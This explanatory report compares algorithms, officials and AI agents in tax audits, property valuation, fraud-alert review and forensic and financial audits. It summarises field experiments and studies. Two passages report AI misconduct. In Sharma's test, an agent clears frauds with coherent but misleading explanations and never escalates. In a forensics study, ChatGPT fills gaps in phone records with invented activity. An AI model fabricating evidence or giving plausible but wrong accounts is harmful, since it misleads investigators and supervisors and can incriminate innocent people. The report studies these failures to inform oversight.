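The algorithm was a risk score with ten indicators. Four of them compared a firm's tax declarations with reports from customs, government offices and trading partners. For example, a firm might declare sales of 80 million francs when the government alone had paid it 100 million. The other six looked for differences from similar firms, such as unusually low profits. Larger irregularities scored higher, and the algorithm added up the scores over four years of declarations. The researchers chose the weights by judgement and gave less weight to comparisons with similar firms, because a low profit may only mean a bad year.

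Inspectors and the algorithm each selected the firms they ranked highest, so the two groups were not meant to be alike, and any difference between them is part of the result. In the 2019 programme, the firms inspectors chose had average declared sales of roughly $800,000, compared with about $500,000 for those the algorithm chose.

### Why do the published results differ?

The current version of *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) reports that inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to conduct audits selected by the algorithm than audits they had selected themselves. The algorithm's audits detected 47% less evasion and gave worse value for money. Earlier versions of the paper reported quite different results.

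| Version | Algorithm's audits carried out | Evasion detected |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, preliminary | 4 points less often | About the same |
| 2024 abstract | Less often | About the same |
| 2025, first version | 18 points less often | 89% less |
| Current version | 17 points less often | 47% less |

The figure to use is 47%, which appears in the World Bank's record of the study's data and code, Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues' *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* (2026). Two World Bank reviewers, Reyes Retana and Smith (2026), in *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, ran that code and reproduced every table and figure in the main part of the paper. Their check shows that the results follow from the data, but it can't show that inspectors found all the evasion. The 89% figure still circulates because it appears in an earlier abstract of *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* and in the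 version that Bachas and colleagues published through the Centre for Economic Policy Research.

Better records probably explain part of the change from "about the same" to a large shortfall. The 2022 version relied on partial results, which the researchers planned to replace with audit records they were entering by hand. Neither abstract explains the later drop from 89% to 47%. The share of audits carried out barely changed, so the researchers probably revised how they measured the money.

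Percentages like this can depend heavily on the method. Suppose inspectors find 10 million francs of evasion in each of six audits out of ten, and the algorithm's ten audits find the same amount in each of five. The algorithm's total is 17% lower. Economists often compare the logarithms of such amounts, adding one first because zero has no logarithm. That method gives a shortfall of 80% if the amounts are in francs, but 21% if they are in millions of francs. The trial's registration by Bachas and colleagues listed logarithms and a similar transformation among the planned measures, but it is only a guess that this explains the revision. The exact percentage therefore deserves little weight, though the direction has been the same in both of the later versions.

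### Did inspectors choose better firms or try harder?

The inspectors who chose half of the firms also carried out all the audits. They could see which cases on their lists they or their managers had chosen. The rest, chosen by the algorithm or at random, were all labelled "New methods". These shares are calculated from the number of audits the inspectors started, which the 2022 version gives.

| | Inspectors' choices | Algorithm's choices | Random choices |
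|---|---|---|---|
| Full audits, 2018 | 83% | 64% | None planned |
| Full audits, 2019 | 58% | 45% | None planned |
| Full audits, 2020 | 35% | 21% | None planned |
| Desk audits, 2018 | 68% | 43% | 39% |
| Desk audits, 2019 | 36% | 24% | 25% |
| Desk audits, 2020 | 5% | 6% | None planned |

Inspectors started the algorithm's desk audits about as rarely as the random ones. If they had judged each file on its merits, they should have started more of the algorithm's, unless the risk score was nearly worthless. Inspectors did prefer large firms, and the algorithm chose smaller ones, but the gap in full audits remained among firms of almost every size. Brockmeyer (2024) reports that the firms' recorded characteristics can't explain the gap either, so the label itself may have put inspectors off.

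Over the three years, officials started 2,071 desk audits of cases that were on no list, nearly seven times the 300 they started from the algorithm's list. So a shortage of time alone doesn't explain why they started so few of the algorithm's cases.

Audits that never start can by themselves cause a large shortfall in the evasion found. Over the three years, inspectors started 57% of the full audits they had chosen and 44% of those the algorithm had chosen. Even if every completed audit had found the same amount of evasion, the algorithm's list would have produced 23% less.

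But the algorithm's choices also did worse once an audit was under way. In the preliminary results, the desk audits it chose were about 8 percentage points less likely than the inspectors' to end in a demand for money, and randomly chosen ones were about 15 points less likely. The algorithm therefore seems to have chosen better than chance but worse than an inspector.

The algorithm's weakness was a lack of data. Only about 28% of taxpayers appeared in the records from customs, government offices or trading partners. The algorithm's full audits were about 10 percentage points more likely than the inspectors' to find evasion when a firm appeared in these records, and about 11 points less likely when it didn't. We would expect this if inspectors know things that aren't in the database. Inspectors in Senegal specialise by industry or district, so one of them might know that a restaurant is full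 every night although it declares hardly any sales. With no outside record to contradict the declaration, the algorithm would have little evidence of evasion.

Bachas and colleagues attribute the result to the inspectors' expertise, the complexity of the task and the limits of the data. That is plausible, but the experiment can't rule out that inspectors put more effort into cases they had picked themselves. The tax authority urged them to treat both kinds of case alike but couldn't legally change their pay to encourage it. Giving inspectors the algorithm's reasons and an organized file of the firm's data made them 3.5 percentage points more likely to start a desk audit, but didn't improve what the audits found.

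A better test would hide from inspectors how each firm was chosen, much as Britain's benefits department hides the model's flag from its reviewers. It would also have each inspector audit some firms that a colleague chose. If the colleagues' choices still produced better results than the algorithm's, that would show that inspectors are better at choosing. The test would be slightly unfair to inspectors, because what an inspector knows about a restaurant may help her audit it as well as choose it, and a colleague may not know the same things.

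An experiment in Peru also suggests that algorithms can be worse than managers at assigning cases. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, randomly gave analysts at the country's environmental enforcement agency a list of cases drawn up by either a manager or an algorithm. The share of cases finished on time was 5 percentage points lower with the algorithm's lists, perhaps because a manager knows which analysts are good at mining cases and which are already overloaded. Suggested completion dates, which the researchers assigned separately and at random, raised the share by about 4 points, nearly as much as using a manager instead of an algorithm. These results measure speed, not whether the analysts decided the cases correctly.

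### Cost and corruption

The algorithm's audits were poor value for money even though they were quicker. Averages from the 2019 programme, which are also preliminary, may explain why.

| | Inspectors' choices | Algorithm's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Days spent per audit | 41 | 19 |
| Audits that ended in a demand | 57% | 31% |
| Typical final demand, in francs | 30 million | 19 million |

Inspectors spent about 72 days for each tax demand from firms they chose themselves and 62 for each from firms the algorithm chose. But the demands on the inspectors' choices were so much larger that each day of work brought in nearly 40% more. This calculation is rough because it mixes full and desk audits and leaves out the time spent choosing firms, which an algorithm reduces.

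The sums of money are a poor measure of mistakes. On these figures, 69% of the audits chosen by the algorithm ended without a tax demand, compared with 43% of those chosen by officials, though some of the firms that received no demand may have been evading tax that the inspector failed to find.

Choosing firms by formula did not measurably reduce corruption in Senegal, even though inspectors could no longer spare a friend or threaten an enemy with an audit. One reason may be that the researchers planned to measure corruption by asking taxpayers about bribes, gifts and attempts at collusion, which firms may not admit to. Another is that the algorithm only selected the firms, while the inspector still ran the audit and negotiated the bill. In the office for lawyers, doctors and other professionals, the confirmed amount after a full audit averaged 57% of the first demand. Many of those reductions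 were probably proper, but a corrupt inspector would have had plenty of room to lower a bill in exchange for a bribe.

### Would machine learning have done better?

Bachas and colleagues used a simple formula so that inspectors could understand it, and because Senegal had few digital records of past audits from which a model could learn. An early attempt at machine learning had predicted past evasion about as well as the simple indicators did. The researchers later tested what machine learning might have achieved, using a random forest, according to Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues' *README* (2025), the guide to their code. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the firm. The researchers estimate that it would have raised the evasion detected only moderately.

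Studies elsewhere are more favourable to algorithms. *Refining Public Policies with Machine Learning* estimates that replacing the least promising 10% of audits with an algorithm's choices would raise detected evasion by as much as 38% and the amount paid back by 29%. In Pakistan, according to a research summary by the EU Tax Observatory, audits chosen by machine learning would bring in about $2,800 each after costs, whereas the real programme lost about $1,700 per audit. The same research found that it was better to choose audits for their long-run effect on compliance than for the money they recover immediately, so an algorithm trained only to find large sums can predict them accurately and still not choose the best audits.

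Much of the difference may come from the data, but estimates of this kind also have an advantage over a real programme because they assume that every audit is carried out. If a better score finds 30% more evasion per audit, but inspectors start 44% of the audits on the list instead of 57%, as they did in Senegal, the whole gain disappears.

### Valuing homes in Dakar

Senegal taxes property on the rent it would fetch, but the authorities had almost no records of rents or sale prices, so officials visited each property and estimated a value. In *Discretion versus Algorithms*, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026) tested alternatives to this method during a property census in Dakar, the capital, between 2021 and 2023. They randomly divided 94 neighbourhoods, with more than 41,600 properties, into two equal groups.

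In one half, officials valued properties by judgement, as before. In the other, they recorded what they saw, and an algorithm combined this with satellite data to produce a value. According to the World Bank's account of the project, they entered 18 features, such as the type of fence and whether there was a balcony. The researchers also valued properties in this half with a second algorithm that used only location and built area and required no input from officials.

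Certified real estate assessors valued 2,289 of the properties, and the researchers treated those values as correct. Their main measure of error was the gap between the assessor's value and the value on the tax roll.

| Method | Average gap, with officials' judgement as 100 | Tax rate on the most expensive fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Officials' judgement | 100 | 1.7% |
| Officials record features, algorithm sets value | 55 | 5.2% |
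| Algorithm alone | 44 | 6.6% |
| What the tax code implies | 0 | 8.6% |

Officials undervalued most properties, especially expensive ones. Owners of the cheapest fifth of properties paid tax at a rate of 3.8%, more than twice the rate for the most expensive fifth. Differences between the individual officials who visited explained 34% of the variation in the gap.

The hybrid did worse than the simpler algorithm because the officials had entered some of the features wrongly, even though its formula, which used more features, had fitted the assessors' values better during development. This failure differs from those in most of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, because the officials introduced errors through the data they supplied and never saw a recommendation they could override.

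Knebelmann and colleagues conclude that officials undervalued expensive houses mostly because they lacked knowledge. To test whether corruption was the cause, the researchers showed officials photographs of properties and asked for values, with nothing to gain from a low answer. The officials still undervalued the expensive ones, as they had in the field. They also valued the same property 31% lower when the description said that the owner was retired. The researchers estimate that more training or practice wouldn't have helped much.

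The officials were less likely than the algorithm to overvalue the cheapest homes, and their results came closer to the algorithm's when they had met the owner or the property was rented. Undervaluing a mansion costs the treasury money, like a missed fraud, while overvaluing a poor household's home is closer to a false accusation. Knebelmann and colleagues suggest leaving the cheapest fifth of properties to officials if the government wants to avoid overvaluing poor households' homes, and using the simpler algorithm for the rest. The tax office would need a way to identify the cheapest fifth before valuing them, perhaps by neighbourhood.

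The comparison favours the algorithms in one respect, because the researchers built them from 4,916 assessor valuations and then judged them against assessors' opinions. If assessors share a habit, such as overvaluing new buildings, the algorithms would reproduce it and still score well. Only one assessor visited each property, so the assessors' own errors are unknown. The researchers tested the algorithms on properties that hadn't been used to build them, and rebuilt them from values collected in surveys. The rebuilt versions were less accurate than the originals but still more accurate than the officials.

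### Why the two experiments disagree

Both experiments took place in the same country, with the same tax administration and one researcher in common. But they differed in at least four ways, so we can't conclude from them that algorithms work better for homes and people for companies.

The property algorithm could learn from thousands of correct answers, but the audit score had almost none, so the researchers set its weights using their own judgement. The audit data also covered what firms had declared much better than what they had hidden, whereas a satellite can measure a house without the owner's cooperation.

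The property study also had an independent benchmark, whereas the audit study counted evasion only if an inspector found it. Those inspectors had a reason to prove their own selections right. If an algorithm correctly picked a clever evader but the inspector gave up, the pick would have counted as a failure.

The officials in the two studies also differed in what they knew. The audit experiment involved specialists, many of whom dealt with the same industry or district year after year. The property census sent 268 officials from door to door, and most of them had little idea what an expensive house would rent for. Discretion is worth keeping when officials have relevant knowledge that is missing from the data, and an office can check whether they do. If officials are right more often than a formula in the cases where they depart from it, they know something useful. If two officials give the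 same house very different values, at least one of them lacks that knowledge.

Finally, the algorithm's valuation was complete once it was produced, but its choice of a firm led to a result only if someone else then did weeks of work.

Valuation is also a different task from detection. Nearly every home has a market rent, and a 10% error in estimating it is small. People try to conceal evasion, and they react to the method used to find it. Bachas and colleagues cite research in which firms that were checked against outside records moved their evasion to items that were harder to verify. Owners can't easily change a house's size or location. The property result is thus good evidence for using algorithms to measure things that people can't hide, but fairly weak evidence for using them to find fraud.

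### City inspectors who could ignore the ranking

A restaurant inspector can usually spot a dirty kitchen once she is in it, but she first has to choose which kitchens to visit. In *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (2024), Kim, Glaeser and colleagues studied a pilot in a city inspections department that gave inspectors rankings from two algorithms, one much simpler than the other. Both predicted violations substantially better than the department's usual approach, so even basic data would have helped.

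The gains did not carry over into the inspectors' decisions. Inspectors could depart from the rankings and often did, partly to serve other aims of the department, but this did not improve the results. This is nearly the reverse of the audit experiment, where officials found more when they chose the cases themselves.

Some of those departures may still have been sensible. An inspector who visits three restaurants on one street saves driving time, and a department may want every kitchen to get a visit eventually, however clean its record. If the ranking ignores these aims, each departure will look like a mistake in a study that counts violations. A department could add travel time and overdue visits to the ranking, then ask inspectors to give a reason whenever they depart from it and check whether those reasons predict violations.

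### Random audits and race in the United States

Unlike Senegal, the United States has a large set of random tax audits, which the IRS conducts through its National Research Program. These audits avoid the selective labels problem and let researchers test a selection rule that nobody has used. Suppose auditors examine 10,000 random returns and find serious errors in 2,000. A new rule would have picked 500 of the 10,000, including 300 with serious errors. Its precision is 60%, and it would have caught 15% of the bad returns that auditors can detect.

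Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, used both random and ordinary audits to study whom the IRS selects. The agency doesn't record race, so the researchers estimated it from names and neighbourhoods. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else, and that most of the disparity arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-paid workers.

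When the researchers simulated a programme that picked the returns with the most underreported tax, it did not audit Black taxpayers at a higher rate, so more evasion by Black taxpayers does not explain the disparity. The disparity tended to grow when the simulated programme looked for wrongly claimed credits instead of all unpaid tax, limited the number of complicated returns it picked, or tried to minimise the no-change rate, which is the share of audits that don't change the tax bill.

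Minimising the no-change rate steers auditors towards errors that are small and easy to prove, although it seems to protect honest people because a no-change audit usually looks like a false positive. If one return has a 90% chance of a $1,000 error and another has a 50% chance of a $10,000 error, an office that wants few no-change audits picks the first. It can expect to recover $900 from that return, compared with $5,000 from the second. Low-paid employees with simple returns are more likely to resemble the first case, and business owners the second. A selection model can therefore meet its target and have a low error rate among the people it flags, while missing most of the unpaid tax and putting the burden of audits on one group.

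GAO reported in 2023 that more than 80% of the IRS's audits of large partnerships had ended with no change to the return. The IRS has since begun to use machine learning to help choose which large partnerships to audit. The earlier no-change rate is an imperfect baseline for the new method, because these businesses can have hundreds of partners and several layers of ownership. A no-change audit may mean that the return was honest, or that the auditors couldn't follow the money through the layers, and a better selection model would reduce only the first kind. Having more experienced staff re-examine some closed audits without seeing the original results could help the IRS estimate how common each kind is.

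## How do analysts, models and AI agents compare in reviewing fraud alerts and case files?

A fraud analyst often has about a minute to review each payment, while a tax auditor can spend weeks on one company. In the more realistic of two experiments with working analysts, a model's risk score made them faster but did not clearly save money, and explanations of the score slowed them down. AI agents can now investigate doubtful cases too, but in a small 2026 test an agent made more mistakes than the model whose cases it reviewed.

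### How an alert queue works

A bank's model scores every payment or account application for fraud risk. Software approves those that score below one threshold and often blocks those above a higher one. The cases in between go into a queue. An analyst opens each alert, looks at details such as the delivery address, the device and the card's history, and decides whether to clear the payment, block it or pass it to a senior colleague. If the pattern suggests money laundering, the bank may also have to report it to the authorities.

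*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) examines a large online retailer with this kind of queue. The retailer's model scored orders from 0 to 1,000. Software approved those below 500 (82.1% of all orders) and rejected those above 617 (3.2%). The rest went to analysts. Only 15% of these orders were fraudulent, so about 85% of the alerts were false.

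As in the earlier tax example, most alerts are false because real cases are rare. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) used a million artificial bank account applications, 1.1% of them fraudulent, modelled on a real bank's records. The results imply that 89% of the model's alerts were false at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of honest applications, and about 94% at a looser threshold that wrongly flagged 15%.

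A bank is also more likely to learn that an analyst cleared a fraudulent payment than that she blocked a genuine one. The cardholder will usually dispute a fraudulent charge, but a customer whose genuine payment is blocked may use another card, and the bank may never find out about the mistake.

### Do a score and an explanation help analysts?

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) asked three professional fraud analysts to review orders from that retailer's queue. The analysts first saw only the transaction data, then the model's score as well, and finally an explanation too. The explanation listed the six details that had moved the score most, with those that raised it in red and those that lowered it in green. The researchers tried three common methods of producing these lists.

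Amarasinghe and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the same analysts but made it more like their real job. Jesus and colleagues had picked the orders so that half were fraudulent, whereas the new experiment kept the true share of 15%. Analysts could now escalate an order to a senior colleague, and they reviewed 500 orders in each condition instead of 200 or 300. The researchers also measured how much the analysts' mistakes would cost the retailer.

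| What analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds per order, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Seconds per order, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 60 | 76.6% | 79 | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 45 | 82.2% | 51 | 8.9% |
| Data, score and explanation | 56.5–59.7% | 43–50 | 80.9–83.2% | 58–67 | 9.7–11.6% |

In 2021, the score made analysts faster but less accurate, and explanations seemed to recover some of the lost accuracy. In 2022, the score made them faster and more accurate, while explanations slowed them down without improving their decisions.

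The last column measures the revenue lost through mistakes as a share of what the retailer would have earned with perfect decisions. Amarasinghe and colleagues assumed that a genuine $100 order is worth $400, the sale plus $300 of later purchases. If an analyst wrongly blocks it, the retailer has a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the later purchases, for an expected loss of $50 + $30 = $80. A fraudulent $100 order that gets through costs $300, because the retailer loses the goods, pays a surcharge and may attract more fraud. Missing a fraud is therefore nearly four times as costly as blocking a genuine order of the same size. The same mistake on a $1,000 order counts ten times as much as on a $100 one.

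This measure explains why the score improved accuracy in 2022 but made little difference to revenue. With the score, analysts wrongly blocked 12.0% of genuine orders instead of 18.7%, but still caught only about half of the frauds. They had mostly reduced wrongly blocked orders, which cost less than missed frauds. Lost revenue fell from 9.5% to 8.9%, which could easily be due to chance.

Accuracy was a particularly poor measure of performance here. An analyst who approved every order would have been 85% accurate, better than in any condition tested, but would have lost the retailer about 13% of its possible revenue, assuming all orders were the same size.

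However, the measure has its own bias, because it counts only the retailer's lost sales when a customer is wrongly blocked. It leaves out the customer's embarrassment and the time she spends sorting out the problem. A bank that gave those more weight would see more benefit in the score.

The two experiments also disagree about accuracy, so the change of measure can't fully explain their different results. Part of the difference comes from the 2021 experiment's artificial mix of half fraudulent and half genuine orders. If the analysts had made errors at the same rates in a queue with 15% fraud, they would have been 77% accurate with data only, 72% with the score and 78% to 80% with explanations. Explanations would then have been slightly better than data alone instead of worse. The score would still have reduced accuracy, but the evidence for that effect was weak (p = 0.08). Analysts who expect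 mostly genuine orders may also judge differently when half are fraudulent.

In 2022, the score saved time mainly by making analysts more willing to decide orders themselves. They escalated 5.9% of orders with data only and 2.2% with the score. The researchers added ten minutes for every escalated order, so the drop in escalations accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved per order. They also assumed that the senior analyst always decided these orders correctly.

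Both experiments ran the conditions in the same order, so practice may also have made the analysts faster. Only three analysts took part, although they were the organisation's entire staff for this work. Neither experiment tested the software on its own, so we can't tell whether the analysts improved on it.

### Assigning alerts to the right analyst

One analyst may be good at spotting stolen cards and another at spotting false identities. Deferral, which earlier sections described as a choice between software and a person, can also choose among several people. The method that Alves and colleagues developed in 2024 has four steps:

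1. Collect past alerts with a known answer and a decision by one analyst.
2. Train one model to estimate the chance of fraud in each case, and another to predict whether a particular analyst will judge that case correctly.
3. Give more weight in training to the costlier mistakes.
4. For each batch, such as a day's alerts, search for the assignment with the lowest expected cost. Every alert goes to one analyst or to the software, and nobody gets more alerts than she has time for.

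Earlier methods generally assumed that every analyst had judged every past case, which rarely happens in practice. The new method needs only one decision per case. It accounts for analysts' capacity only at the last step, so a manager can adjust capacity when someone is ill without retraining the models.

Suppose Ana and Ben each have time for one more alert, and the office has estimated what their errors would cost on each:

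| Expected cost | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Card payment | $10 | $15 |
| New account | $20 | $60 |

A program that assigns the alerts one at a time would give the card payment to Ana, because she is better at it, and the new account to Ben, for a total of $70. A program that considers both alerts together would give the card payment to Ben and the new account to Ana, for a total of $35. Ana is better at both, but she outperforms Ben by more on the new account.

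The gain depends on how well the office can predict each analyst's mistakes. *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 50 simulated analysts who reviewed the artificial bank applications. The table gives a weighted total of errors, counting each missed fraud as 1 and each honest applicant refused an account as about 0.05. The total for the model alone was 918.

| Type of simulated analyst | Random assignment | Assignment by predicted error |
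|---|---|---|
| All types mixed | 746–768 | 765–789 |
| Standard | 731–742 | 773–788 |
| Strongly influenced by the model's score | 813–816 | 783–810 |
| Relies on only a few details | 752–766 | 737–755 |
| Biased against older applicants | 712–736 | 682–714 |

With a mixed team, assigning alerts at random worked better than trying to match them to analysts. The researchers suggest this was because the training data contained too few frauds to predict which analysts would miss one. Matching helped only when the analysts' habits were simple enough to learn, such as a consistent bias against older people. A bank would therefore need a long record of each analyst's decisions for matching to help much, and the analysts' habits may change before the record is long enough.

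The analysts who relied most on the model's score reduced its errors least, perhaps because they often repeated its mistakes. Extra review also brought little benefit beyond a certain point. With the mixed team and random assignment, letting people review up to half of all applications instead of a fifth cut the average cost only from about 757 to 754. These figures exclude the analysts' wages, so the extra review would almost certainly have cost more than it saved.

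These results can't show that real analysts would improve on the model. The researchers simulated each analyst's decision by taking the right answer and changing it to the wrong one with some probability. The simulated analysts therefore had information that the model lacked, whereas a real analyst may have only the same application form. The researchers also assumed that missing one fraud is as bad as refusing a bank account to about 19 honest people. They derived that ratio from a target for false positives, not from anyone's actual losses.

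On teams of nine simulated analysts, the 2024 method cut the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with other ways of assigning alerts. But the software handled only about a tenth of the alerts in these tests, and the analysts handled the rest. The tests therefore mainly compared ways of dividing work among people, and were a weaker test of whether the people were needed.

### When an agent reviews the model's doubtful cases

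Rahil Sharma's *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (July 2026) tested whether an AI agent that investigates doubtful alerts improves on the classifier, the model that scores the transactions. Sharma gave an agent running on Llama 3.3, a language model from 2024, 60 simulated mobile money payments that the classifier had scored between 0.2 and 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Half of the payments were fraudulent.

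The agent could look up the payment's details, the classifier's score and the reasons for it, the other accounts connected to the payment, and the most similar past payments, both fraudulent and honest. It then had to answer "fraud", "not fraud" or "escalate", and it never chose "escalate".

The agent was right in 39 cases. Treating every classifier score of at least 0.5 as fraud would have been right in 43. The two methods gave the same answer in 52 cases, and both were wrong in 15 of those. In the other eight, the classifier indicated fraud and the agent cleared the payment. The agent corrected a false positive in two of these cases, where the payment was legitimate, and missed fraud that the classifier had caught in the other six.

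A split of six to two among eight cases could easily be chance. The half-and-half sample also makes the agent look worse than it might in a real queue, where fraud is much rarer. Among test payments with similar scores, only about 0.18% were fraudulent. If the agent's error rates held there, it would wrongly flag about 665 fewer honest payments than the classifier in every 10,000 cases and miss about four more frauds. It would make far fewer mistakes overall, and a bank would prefer it unless a missed fraud cost more than about 185 times as much as a false flag. These figures rest on only two corrected cases, so they are unreliable, and the bank could probably get a similar result by raising the classifier's threshold. But the test doesn't show that the agent would do worse than the classifier in practice.

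The more lasting problem is that the agent had little new evidence. Everything it looked up came from the records used for the classifier's score, so it could only weigh the same information differently. A newer language model might weigh it better, but those records still wouldn't show that the account holder had reported her phone stolen.

In another part of the study, Sharma added 40 artificial fraud rings to the data, each moving money through five accounts. The ordinary classifier caught 30 of the 39 ring payments in the test. A version that also had information about connections between accounts caught all 39, but did slightly worse on the original frauds. Payments from the same rings appeared in its training data, so a new ring might be harder to catch.

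Simulated data can also make software look much better than it is. An early version of the classifier ranked frauds above honest payments almost perfectly, scoring 0.998 out of 1. Sharma found that it was relying on a pattern created by the simulator. The sender's balance changed by exactly the right amount in 99.45% of frauds but in only 21.3% of honest payments. Without the sender's balances, the score fell to 0.768.

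### Why a good explanation can mislead

The agent gave a coherent reason each time it cleared a fraudulent payment. One of these frauds was a large withdrawal through an account that had received money from nine different senders. The classifier put the chance of fraud at 0.677. The agent called that score "the strongest piece of evidence" and noted that the nine senders could be suspicious, but it cleared the withdrawal because the closest match among honest payments on record was more similar than the closest match among frauds.

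A supervisor could check every fact in that explanation and find no mistake. The agent erred by giving too much weight to the payment's similarity to past cases, which a fraudster can produce by imitating ordinary payments. It gave the same kind of reason in all eight cases where it disagreed with the classifier. Because that reason looks sound in a single file, a reviewer would notice the pattern only by comparing several.

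Sharma describes these explanations as a source of "misplaced confidence", but no analysts read them, so the study didn't measure confidence. Amarasinghe and colleagues did measure analysts' confidence, though with explanations that were short lists instead of written arguments. Analysts were sure of 12% of their decisions with data only, 24% with the score, and 27% to 36% with explanations. Their decisions were no better with explanations than with the score alone. The explanation method that made them most confident also had the highest loss of revenue, although that difference could be due to chance.

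The analysts could recognise a bad explanation, and rated the information much lower when the researchers showed them irrelevant details, such as the last digits of an internet address. Yet the retailer's losses were about the same as with genuine explanations. The analysts' confidence seems to have depended on whether the explanation looked sensible, which was a poor guide to whether their decision was right.

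A bank can deal with this by recording how often the agent is right when it disagrees with the classifier. Sharma tried a rule that sends a case to a person if the agent disagrees with a fairly confident classifier score (0.35 or lower, or 0.65 or higher). The rule picked out two of the 60 cases, and the agent was wrong in both. But Sharma designed the rule after seeing these same cases. The agent was right on only 67% of the other 58, compared with 72% for the classifier on all 60, so the rule left most of the agent's mistakes in place.

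### ChatGPT and human investigators in digital forensics

Computer crime investigators have to make sense of whole case files, such as the contents of a seized phone. *AI Agents vs. Human Investigators* (Sudhakaran and Kshetri, 2026) compared ChatGPT with forensic researchers at the Florida Institute of Technology on five tasks: finding malicious software in copies of computer memory, identifying who sent a fraudulent email, reconstructing a phone user's activity from incomplete data, judging whether a video was genuine, and finding an employee who was misusing access.

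By their account, ChatGPT made both kinds of error. It labelled harmless programs as malicious and treated after-hours maintenance as suspicious, but accepted a fake video as real. It also filled gaps in the phone's records with invented activity, whereas a researcher marked the data as missing. An invented event is especially dangerous in a case file because it could incriminate an innocent person or give a guilty one an alibi.

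The comparison between the researchers and ChatGPT wasn't equal. The researchers checked files against databases of known malicious software and compared unusual logins with work schedules and support tickets. For the memory task, ChatGPT got a basic request to analyse the data "as a forensic investigator". Some of its mistakes may therefore reflect limited instructions and information, and an agent with access to the same databases and schedules might avoid them.

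Sudhakaran and Kshetri tested only 20 cases or prompts and checked the results by hand. With so few cases, an investigator who correctly cleared all ten clean memory copies in the test could still have an actual false positive rate as high as about 30%.

The paper concludes that a hybrid, in which AI sorts the evidence and a person checks it, performs best. But it gives no error rates or times for ChatGPT, the researchers or the hybrid, although its conclusion mentions "quantifying error rates". It describes how a person in the hybrid would correct the AI's mistakes in each task, which assumes that the person would notice them. That assumption needs to be tested, and the fraud analysts missed about half of the frauds even with a score in front of them.

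## Does AI assistance make auditors and document checkers more accurate?

In a randomised study published in 2026, law students with an AI assistant checked court files against a list of legal requirements faster and more accurately than students without one. The evidence that AI helps with company audits is much weaker. Accountants who use AI serve more clients and keep more detailed books, but that doesn't show that they or their auditors catch more false entries.

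### Samples and full populations

A financial audit is an independent check for material misstatements in a company's accounts, meaning errors or fraud large enough to affect a lender's or investor's decisions. A large company may record millions of transactions a year, and checking one properly can involve comparing an invoice with a delivery note and a bank statement, or writing to the customer. Auditors therefore check a sample and draw conclusions about the rest.

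A sample can miss rare errors. Suppose a company has 200,000 sales invoices, of which 400 are fictitious. A random sample of 100 has an 18% chance of including any of them. If all 100 are genuine, the auditor can be 95% confident that no more than about 3% of the invoices are fictitious, but that could still be 6,000 invoices. Auditors can improve their chances by choosing large or unusual items.

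Software can test every transaction instead. Britain's Financial Reporting Council studied the six largest audit firms in its *Thematic Review* (2025) and reported that firms had begun to use machine-learning tools, which can search all of a company's journal entries or sales for unusual ones. Suppose such a tool flags 300 of the 400 fictitious invoices and 1% of the genuine ones. The auditors then have 2,296 exceptions to clear, of which 87% are false alarms. Clearing them all at 20 minutes each would take about 765 hours.

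The tool is useful even if the auditors can't clear every exception it flags. If they check 100 of the exceptions at random, they can expect to find about 13 fictitious invoices and are almost certain to find at least one. To learn about the 100 fictitious invoices that the tool passed, they would need to check a random sample of the unflagged invoices, just as a tax office needs some random audits.

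Testing everything removes the risk that a false invoice is never checked, but it can also mean testing each item less thoroughly. A tool that compares invoices with the company's own delivery records will pass a fictitious sale if the fraudster also entered a fictitious delivery. An auditor who writes to the customer might discover that the customer doesn't exist. The regulator, the FRC, says in its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) that results covering a whole population may be less conclusive about each item than traditional audit work.

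### When auditors discount evidence from an AI

Some of the largest figures in a company's accounts are estimates, such as how much a bank will lose on its loans. The bank's managers produce the estimate, and the auditor may ask a specialist for a second opinion. Audit firms are building AI systems to do some of this specialist work.

*Man Versus Machine* (Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) tested how auditors respond when a second opinion contradicts the managers' estimate. Some auditors received the contradictory evidence from a human specialist, and others from their firm's AI system. Those who received it from the AI proposed smaller adjustments to the estimate. The difference was greatest when the managers had used relatively objective inputs, perhaps because an estimate based on them seems easier to defend.

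This is algorithm aversion, the tendency to discount advice more when it comes from a computer than when the same advice comes from a person. It is the opposite of automation bias. In an invented example, a bank expects to lose $50 million on its loans, but the evidence points to $70 million. An auditor might propose adding $16 million if a specialist supplied that evidence, but only $10 million if an AI did. If $70 million is right, the accounts would still be wrong by $4 million with the specialist's evidence and by $10 million with the AI's.

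Aversion to the AI therefore produces a false negative when the AI is right, because some or all of the misstatement stays in the accounts, but it prevents a needless correction when the AI is wrong. The experiment shows that auditors gave the AI's evidence less weight, but not that doing so would be a mistake with every AI system. An auditor who knew that her firm's system was often wrong would be right to discount its evidence.

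*Evidence specificity and auditors heuristic responses to human and non human specialists* (Commerford and Holman, 2022) suggests that auditors use the source of evidence as a mental shortcut, particularly when they aren't thinking hard about the evidence. If so, a firm could reduce this reliance by having auditors assess the evidence before they learn its source.

Firms could also try to make auditors trust the system more. Gies College of Business (2025) reports on a later study by Jenny Ulla and Benjamin Commerford, who both worked on the 2022 experiment. The study found that how a firm describes an AI's ability to adapt affects how much people rely on it. But a better description doesn't make the system more accurate. If the system is poor, greater trust will only replace errors from rejecting good advice with errors from accepting bad advice.

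### What did AI change in accounting firms?

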